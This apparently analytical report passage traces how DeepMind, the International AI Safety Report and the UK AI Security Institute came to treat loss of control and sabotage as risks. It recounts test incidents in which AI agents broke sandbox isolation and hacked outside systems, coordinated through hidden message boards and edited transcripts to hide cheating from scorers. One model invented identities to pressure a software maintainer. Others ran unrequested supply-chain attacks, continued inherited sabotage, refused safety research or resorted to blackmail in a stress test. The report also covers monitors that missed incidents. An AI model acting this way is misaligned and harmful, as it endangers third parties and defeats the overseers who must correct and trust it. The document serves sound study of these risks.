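| 2.0, February 2025 | DeepMind adds "deceptive alignment" and proposes automated monitoring for it. |
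| 3.0, September 2025 | DeepMind addresses models that might stop their operators from directing, modifying or shutting them down. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | DeepMind combines misalignment with AI research in one category and sets a process for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. |

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defined deceptive alignment as "the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control". The company did not know how likely models were to develop the abilities needed to do this, but thought the field should prepare for the possibility. Two months later, OpenAI responded to similar uncertainty by keeping comparable risks in its research categories.

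Google DeepMind's new category had little force for more than a year. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still described the capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so a model could reach one of these levels without triggering a defined decision about whether to release it.

The same version did have firmer rules for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that developers would probably use such models in their own work, where misaligned behaviour could do damage before any public release. DeepMind therefore extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low.

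Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was the first to tie a misalignment threshold to required action. A model reaches the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level if it is good enough at understanding its circumstances and getting round basic oversight that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If that risk is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

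The requirements are lighter than for DeepMind's critical levels, which apply to severe harm and require a safety case. DeepMind can also accept the risk at this level if it finds that its safeguards are good enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The second finding would be hard to trust, because a model reaches the threshold only if it is good at discovering details of its situation and evading oversight.

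*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### Twelve companies, few of which named the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the frameworks of 12 developers that signed the Seoul commitments, some of them after the summit. Google's framework lists misalignment, while those of xAI and the South Korean company Naver list loss of control. Microsoft, Magic and G42 list related dangers, such as advanced autonomy or a model's ability to replicate itself. Meta's categories are cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and NVIDIA's list includes unlawful discrimination but no danger from a model that escapes control. None of the 12 has a separate category for sabotage.

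The comparison covers the frameworks as of the report's publication in February 2026, so it uses version 3.0 of DeepMind's. It also records only the headline categories. A company can do substantial work on misalignment under another heading, as Anthropic's policy shows, and a company that lists the risk may do very little about it.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded 12 companies' frameworks, criticises them for commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily predict what a company would do or tell whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The Seoul commitments got companies to publish frameworks but left them a lot of freedom over the contents.

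### How the International AI Safety Report classes loss of control

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific review. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of the review's advisory panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and its independent experts have full discretion over the content.

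The international report classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary failures of reliability. Malicious use is a separate category, and a third, "systemic risks", includes effects on society such as job losses. The EU uses "systemic risk" differently, and its Code applies the term to loss of control. The different labels don't mean that one group of experts takes the danger more seriously.

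"Malfunction" is not a perfect description either. Both editions note that a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape control, which would be closer to misuse. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop overseeing it, and they concentrate on the active kind.

The definition changed slightly between editions. In January 2025 it required a system to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", and in February 2026 it required that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The later edition also separates these scenarios from present-day cases of unintended behaviour. The hypothetical billing agent from the first section would count as a reliability problem by this standard.

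In 2025 the report considered two conditions for active loss of control: whether AI systems would have the necessary capabilities, and whether they would use them. In 2026 it added a third, the deployment environment, which covers how important the connected systems are and what the AI can reach and has permission to do. This gives more responsibility to the organisations that install AI systems. A company cannot easily change a model's propensities after buying access to it, but it can refuse to let the model turn off its own monitoring.

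The experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. In the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, some considered it implausible in the next several years, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought its potential severity made it worth attention. The 2026 edition describes two groups, those who considered it implausible and those who considered it likely enough to merit attention. Neither edition gives the number of experts who held each view, so officials could not tell from them what most experts believed.

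Much of the disagreement concerns what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. Sceptics argued that AI would never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. But some researchers pointed to mathematical models in which a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. The 2025 report describes important weaknesses in those models. Some assume, for simplicity, that every way a system could generalise from its training is equally likely, and many rely on the idea of a system's "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly.

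Experts agreed much more about existing AI, which in 2025 they thought could not create a meaningful risk of active loss of control. A year later, the report found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but still well below the level needed for loss of control. That assessment predates the security incidents of summer 2026.

### Which documents influenced which

The clearest case of borrowing is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda written by scientists from several countries. Its section on loss of control quotes and credits the international report's summary of expert disagreement, and its definition repeats the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still has a section on assessing the risk. The 2026 international report in turn cites the Singapore document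 repeatedly, so the inclusion of loss of control in both does not amount to two independent judgements.

Official texts are connected too. The ministers in Seoul formally noted an interim version of the international report, so they knew of it when they wrote about evading oversight. A California law includes loss of control among the incidents that developers must report. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) links this requirement to an earlier mention in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The shared language makes that link reasonable, but a statement from the legislators would be stronger evidence. The *Playbook* also found no clear, common definition of loss of control in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, so two lists that use the phrase may cover different events.

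Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework cites the British government's 2023 paper that named loss of control, but the citation is weak evidence that the paper influenced DeepMind's choice of risks. It appears in a footnote with documents from METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, and supports a general remark about the wider discussion of safety frameworks. DeepMind had also added deceptive alignment more than a year before this version. The company praised the Seoul commitments as an important step towards common standards. Those commitments help explain why DeepMind published and updated a framework, but not why it included deceptive alignment, because they do not mention misalignment.

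Shared terms can also mislead. In January 2025, the international report defined "deceptive alignment" as misalignment that is hard to detect because a system at first appears harmless. DeepMind adopted the term the following month, but used it for deliberate attempts to undermine human control. The term already existed in the research literature, so both could have taken it from there.

New staff can also bring ideas into government. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, later led research at the British one. Both knew the arguments about misalignment before they joined government. Their appointments make it more likely that the institutes understood those arguments, but do not show who put a particular risk on a list.

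Governments may also add risks to their lists through joint work with developers. In November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes reported on their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. They had no category for sabotage, although Anthropic had published its sabotage evaluations a month earlier.

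## What have tests and incidents shown about misaligned behaviour and sabotage?

When the British and American institutes left sabotage out of their joint test in November 2024, the case for including it rested mainly on theory and on experiments in which researchers had told models to misbehave. Since then, without being told to, AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and have tried to deceive members of the public during a test at AISI.

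Even so, the agents were mostly trying to finish the tasks their testers had set, and investigators have found little evidence of a model secretly pursuing a larger aim of its own. Nearly all the serious cases also come from hacking exercises, in which testers told the agents to attack something and switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Each case therefore involves hacking skill, unintended behaviour and testers' mistakes to varying degrees.

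### Self-replication and hacking

Officials' firmest numbers are for capability. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. A model that can self-replicate can copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running, so switching off the original would no longer stop it. Researchers instruct models to attempt these tasks, so the results do not show whether a model would copy itself unprompted. The tasks are also easier in a laboratory than on a network whose owners are looking for intruders.

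AISI's newest hacking result, from December 2026, is similar evidence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had planted no route into the network, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

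The models in that test did what AISI asked, so their success is not evidence of misalignment. But the skills they showed affect how much damage a misaligned model could do, because an agent that ignores its limits but can't break into anything would usually do little serious harm.

### Routine cheating

Minor misalignment is common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried it at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as taking any shortcut that goes outside the task or breaks its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking a computer that isn't the target. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggested to AISI that cheating depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on the model's ability.

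When the researchers then asked the models about the cheating, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI used an automated monitor to find these cases and treats its figures as a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some.

In one test, a model faced a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. CAISI, the American center, has the same problem and built a tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating.

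### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than its public products have, but tried to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. The agents bypassed both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the agents were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

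Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages in a shared store of software and found a way onto the internet. One internal team noticed some of this late that month. The people who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, so they repaired it and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

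Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group.

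The agents seem to have done all this to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing the exercise. But they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent found the flag in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions. Under either explanation, the attack was useless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method and the agents' scores didn't improve.

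The test contributed to the incident, because an agent that cannot succeed honestly has more reason to cheat. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR found that some tasks were impossible.

The agents went ahead even after recognising that Hugging Face was outside their task, which the impossible tasks don't explain. OpenAI describes one agent hesitating because the action was unauthorised, and another then posting a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. A training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced similar cheating, which became more frequent during the run. If that explanation is right, fixing the impossible tasks would remove one trigger but leave the tendency to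 cheat in place.

The clearest evidence of sabotage is that the agents researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, and sometimes disguised what they had done. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. This was unauthorised damage to oversight, so it is sabotage in the sense used here. It also comes close to scheming, because the agents wanted to hide their cheating from a scorer they believed would read the transcripts. But they did this to protect a passing score, which was the goal the test had given them.

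METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but its investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and could redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long and numerous that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

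OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". Legislators wrote bills in response, and the US government issued guidance on AI incidents in October.

### AISI's 122 runs

While OpenAI was still investigating, AISI had an incident of its own. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent).

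In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. In another case, an agent left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

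AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance had stopped them.

AISI's choices contributed a lot to the incident. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, and the models' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block hacking, were off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The instructions named the networks it could attack and several systems that were out of bounds but, as OpenAI notes in its account, did not explain how it could use the internet. AISI also had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time.

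But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. No one had suggested that they deceive people, either. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Since the attacks failed, the incident is stronger evidence of what the model would try than of how well it could hack.

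AISI's technical report, in a passage Willison quotes, leaves open how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of a game, its behaviour was still careless, but less like a person deciding to deceive someone.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during its own hacking tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

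Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation as too confident, and added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It now thinks the models showed two kinds of misalignment: they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were reckless about possible harm.

The researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped during its original incident as soon as it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

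These incidents began with a mistake in the set-up and became serious because of how the models responded. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore much weaker evidence of sabotage than the Hugging Face breach, where agents tried to hide what they had done.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

After the July incidents, AISI tested for the same behaviour in an environment with a simulated internet, so that no one outside would be exposed to it. It tested GPT-6 Astra there before the model's release, again with the cyber classifiers off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people use. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra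 ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the testers had first given Astra a summary of failed attempts. That may have encouraged it to try something more extreme. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, but an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, so no human overseer had a chance to refuse. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

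AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Vague instructions are less likely to explain this result, though a model that had detected signs of a simulation might be less likely to follow the rules.

A completed attack requires both willingness and skill, so the gap between 29.2 and 6.3 per cent is not purely a difference in alignment. Suppose both models tried an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent. The results would almost exactly match AISI's, even though the two models were equally willing. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activities in general more often than Sol, so skill probably does not explain the whole gap.

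OpenAI reported the opposite from its own tests of simulated browsing and office work, in which Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. The results could both be correct, because a model can behave better in an office and worse in a hacking exercise, particularly when its cyber safeguards are off. The office result matters more to most customers, while the hacking result matters more to a developer that uses the model in security research or a government worried about what happens when the safeguards fail.

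### Would a model sabotage safety research?

Many alignment researchers worry most about sabotage in which a model weakens the research meant to make its successors safe. None of these incidents involved that kind of sabotage, but the AI Security Institute has tested for it directly. In November 2025 it described simulations in which three Anthropic models worked as research assistants inside an AI company. The models could have, for instance, introduced subtle bugs into monitoring tools or corrupted a future model's training data.

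*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, but that two of the models frequently refused to do the safety research. Open refusal is much easier to deal with than sabotage, because the researchers know that the work hasn't been done. It could still be a problem for a company that relies on models to do most of its safety research.

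By April 2026 AISI had expanded the suite to 297 scenarios, which it describes in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. In some of them, the research would threaten the tested model's continued operation. Automated graders read the transcripts and people reviewed the suspicious ones. AISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None sabotaged the work unprompted, and the two newest almost never refused to do it.

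AISI also ran a more artificial test. It gave each model the record of a task in which earlier reasoning and actions showed an attempt at sabotage, then checked whether the model would correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

Mythos Preview was also much more likely to cover up the sabotage. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, its reasoning did not match its outward account of the work in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why.

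A model doing real work would not often inherit half-finished sabotage, but it could where several models share a project. The 7 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would start sabotaging research by itself. AISI thinks models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but this is still an open question.

### Zero cases in 300 runs

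AISI's finding of no unprompted sabotage is encouraging, but it cannot rule out rare sabotage. One clear success proves that a model is capable of sabotage, but measuring how often it would attempt sabotage unprompted takes very many runs if the rate is low.

If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no cases in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So a tester who sees no cases in 300 runs can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. When no cases are seen, dividing three by the number of runs gives this upper limit approximately. The table below applies this rule to a company that runs its agents 50,000 times a day, like the one in the billing example.

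| Runs without a case | Highest rate still consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence | Cases a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 per cent | 500 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1 per cent | 50 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01 per cent | 5 |
| 300,000 | About 0.001 per cent | 1 every two days |

The first row roughly describes the result AISI would have got if it had run each of its 297 scenarios once with a given model. But scenarios resemble one another, so 297 of them may provide less information than 297 independent runs would. They are also not a random sample of the work a model does inside a company. Graders can make mistakes too. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless runs and the true rate of sabotage is 0.1 per cent, then in 10,000 runs it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch at most 10 real cases. AISI's graders did flag some runs, and human reviewers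 concluded that all of these flags were grading errors.

The samples in AISI's July runs were small enough to mislead. Five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. If each had about nine runs, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 28 per cent for any one of them, which is higher than the 21 per cent observed for Mythos 5. The runs were also not independent, because later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI was right to say that it could not yet estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

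### How much the prompt matters

A model's propensity to misbehave also depends heavily on what the tester writes. The original prompt in Opus 4.7's transcript had not specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A company that gives clear instructions might therefore see far fewer problems than the original incident suggests, and one that gives vague instructions could see more than a carefully written test would suggest.

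Researchers disagree about how hard a test can push a model before the results stop being useful. The best-known dispute concerns an Anthropic study in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports how one of the researchers, Lynch, described closing off a model's other options until the harmful one looked best. He said this differed from telling the model to do it, because the model could still have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger emphasised that the study was a stress test and did not represent normal use.

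The defence is reasonable if the question is whether any circumstances would lead a model to commit blackmail. But the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do so in an office, and officials who need to know that also have to test models on ordinary work.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes all of these measurements less reliable. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. These figures are based on what the model wrote in its reasoning, so they would not count cases where it recognised a test without saying so.

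Newer evidence suggests that many models can tell tests from real use. In AISI's April 2026 work on sabotage, all four models could reliably distinguish its scenarios from records of real use when researchers asked them to. This result is not directly comparable with the 20.6 per cent figure, because a model that can make the distinction when asked may not consider it unprompted. The same month, AISI reported putting an open-source agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could learn. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

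A model that knows it is being tested may behave better, as people often assume, which would make the test underestimate the danger. It may also behave worse because it thinks that nobody can get hurt. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure could overstate how often they would harm a real target.

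That is not very reassuring, because in the original incident Mythos 5 also repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, and it was wrong. Anthropic found several points where the model noticed signs of the real internet and reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. A model's statement that it is in a test may reflect an honest belief or serve as an excuse to continue.

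One way around the problem is to examine records of what agents have already done. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its training, testing and other internal work, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. The absence of further cases is useful evidence, but most of the agents in those transcripts may never have had the chance to attack anyone, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate of misbehaviour.

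This approach also depends on the monitor recognising misbehaviour. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors for sabotage and recklessness, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the original incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

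## How did the United Kingdom's institute choose its risks?

Loss of control was on the British institute's list of risks from the start, more than two and a half years before agents in its own tests tried to deceive members of the public. Government policy sets the list, rather than an Act of Parliament, so ministers and the institute's staff have been able to rewrite it several times without a vote in Parliament.

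The table shows the main categories at each stage. It leaves out tests of developers' safeguards, which the institute has kept as a separate line of work.

| Date | Misuse by people | Effects on society | Dangers from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (government discussion paper) | Misuse | Societal impacts | Autonomous systems |
| November 2023 | Dual-use capabilities | Societal impacts | Loss of control |
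| February 2024 | Chemical and biological capabilities, cyber offence | Societal impacts | Autonomous systems |
| May 2025 | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse | Societal resilience, human influence | Autonomous systems |
| December 2025 | Cyber, chemistry and biology | Societal impacts | Autonomy skills, loss of control |

### The first list

The October 2023 paper was part of the government's preparations for the Bletchley summit. The following month Michelle Donelan, who then led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presented Parliament with the plan for an AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for the institute's early evaluations: dual-use capabilities (skills that can be used to help or harm), societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control.

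DSIT wanted loss-of-control evaluations to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to people's attempts to intervene. It also suggested tracking whether AI could help to create more powerful AI. DSIT did not name misalignment or sabotage in its four priorities, although a model would usually have to deceive its operators to sabotage their work unnoticed.

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described losing control of AI completely as "the most unlikely but extreme risk" that the institute would explore. Donelan accepted in her foreword that the existence of some risks was contentious, and quoted I. J. Good's remark that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", so it had to study things that had not happened yet.

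DSIT also had to explain why a government should test models when developers already tested their own. It argued that companies followed no common standard, that outsiders could not verify their results, and that only governments had the sensitive knowledge needed for national security tests. That knowledge matters less for testing loss of control than for testing weapons risks, but the other two arguments apply to both.

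### What a small institute could test

The department employed one AI researcher in June 2023, according to the AI Security Institute. By February 2024 the new institute had about two dozen, still too few to cover everything in Donelan's plan.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) therefore consulted industry and academia and set out a narrower programme in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It chose risks that were "significant and plausible" and that its own staff or partners could test for, so it might leave out a serious risk just because it had not yet found anyone to work on it. It acknowledged other risks that it hoped to cover later.

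Misuse now meant chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence, which the institute thought could cause large-scale harm. The misuse category no longer included disinformation campaigns, which DSIT had listed under dual-use capabilities. "Loss of control" became "autonomous systems", the label from the October paper, but the content hardly changed. The institute still planned to test whether models could copy themselves, deceive people or create more capable models.

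The evidence for this category was thin. At Bletchley, the institute had shown policymakers a demonstration by Apollo Research in which a model traded shares for a fictional company. The model knew that insider trading was illegal, but the company was doing badly, which put it under pressure, and a "colleague" gave it an insider tip. It acted on the tip 70 per cent of the time and often lied about it when its manager asked. The institute warned that the demonstration could not show how likely such behaviour was in real use. In an experiment by Redwood Research, a weaker model checked a stronger model's code and missed planted flaws about half the time.

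The institute had also designed its own test for bias. It described teenagers with various interests to a model and asked what careers they should pursue. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when the parents were affluent and 13 per cent of the time when they were less affluent. The institute planned to do more work on the effects of AI on society.

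### From safety to security

A year later, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in a new government, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would instead gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes that could harm British citizens. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

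In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched "what most people would expect" of such an institute. He argued that its staff were scientists rather than politicians and should not decide what counted as bias. He also made the economic argument that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it.

Dropping freedom of speech probably made little difference, because it had not been one of the institute's evaluation priorities. Bias had been a priority, though it may never have been the main one. DSIT's original plan had promised tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the institute had published results from one such test. Kyle still said that the institute's work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle (2025),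 in *AI Security Institute*).

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the scope of its own institute. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

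The government answered that other parts of the department would deal with bias. In his letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance. As he described them, neither programme would test frontier models for bias before release, so the answer only partly addressed Birtwistle's objection.

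There is a reasonable case for testing for bias outside the institute. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for testing AI in the settings where people use it, with each sector's regulators. A regulator that knows how banks lend money may find discrimination that a general test would miss. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* points out that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise, which leaves concerns about bias insufficiently addressed.

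### Why control and alignment survived

The government's announcement gave only examples of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A reader could have concluded that the institute had dropped loss of control as well as bias.

The institute kept loss of control among the risks it studied. In Munich Kyle also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves. His remarks are the clearest public explanation of why the institute kept the subject, and they suggest that the report had some influence on ministers. Soon afterwards the AI Security Institute was recruiting for two teams, Control and Alignment, specifically "to counter loss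 of control".

Three months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* described this work in much more detail than earlier plans had. The institute now chose risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that advanced AI made particularly worse, and for which a government-backed body was well placed to develop solutions. Its six risk domains included criminal misuse and a new domain, societal resilience, but not bias. Societal resilience covers problems such as excessive reliance on AI and instability in markets where many agents interact.

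The agenda also named sabotage as a research subject. The Autonomous Systems team planned to investigate sabotage of alignment research, which the institute later tested for in Anthropic's models. The team also wanted to measure models' propensities, including self-preservation and attempts to subvert controls. This was a substantial change from early 2024, when the institute had described its evaluations mainly as tests of capability.

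The Control team assumes that a model may have harmful aims, and looks for restrictions and monitoring that would stop it from acting on them. The team concentrates on models used inside AI companies, where they may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. It chose four kinds of subversion for its test environments: stealing a model's weights, stealing other secrets, running unauthorised AI systems inside the company, and sabotaging safety research.

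The Alignment team tries to prevent models from attempting such things at all. According to the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, the team is concerned with systems outside human control that autonomously pursue a course of action that could lead to "egregious harm". It began with honesty because a deceptive model could hide information that its overseers need, and because people could use an honest model for further alignment research with less fear of sabotage.

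Control research resembles the ordinary security work companies do when they restrict and monitor employees who could steal secrets or damage systems. The institute expected to adapt some of those methods to AI agents. This resemblance may have helped control research fit under the institute's new name, although ministers did not give it as a reason.

The institute also pays for outside research through the Alignment Project. The project's partners at launch included Canada's equivalent institute, Amazon and Anthropic, and its advisers include Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser (UK government, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). It funds research on how to stop misaligned systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them (AI Security Institute, *Our priority research areas*).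 By February 2026 it had chosen its first grantees and total funding had reached £27 million (AI Security Institute). The institute also tests Anthropic's models, so it has to keep the two relationships separate.

### From a category to a set of tests

Researchers can't tell what to measure from a name such as "autonomous systems", so the team responsible for that area first works out how a disaster could happen, using methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One method, fault tree analysis, starts with the disaster and works backwards through the failures that would have to combine to cause it. The team then asks which abilities a model would need to get past the controls that developers have or expect to have.

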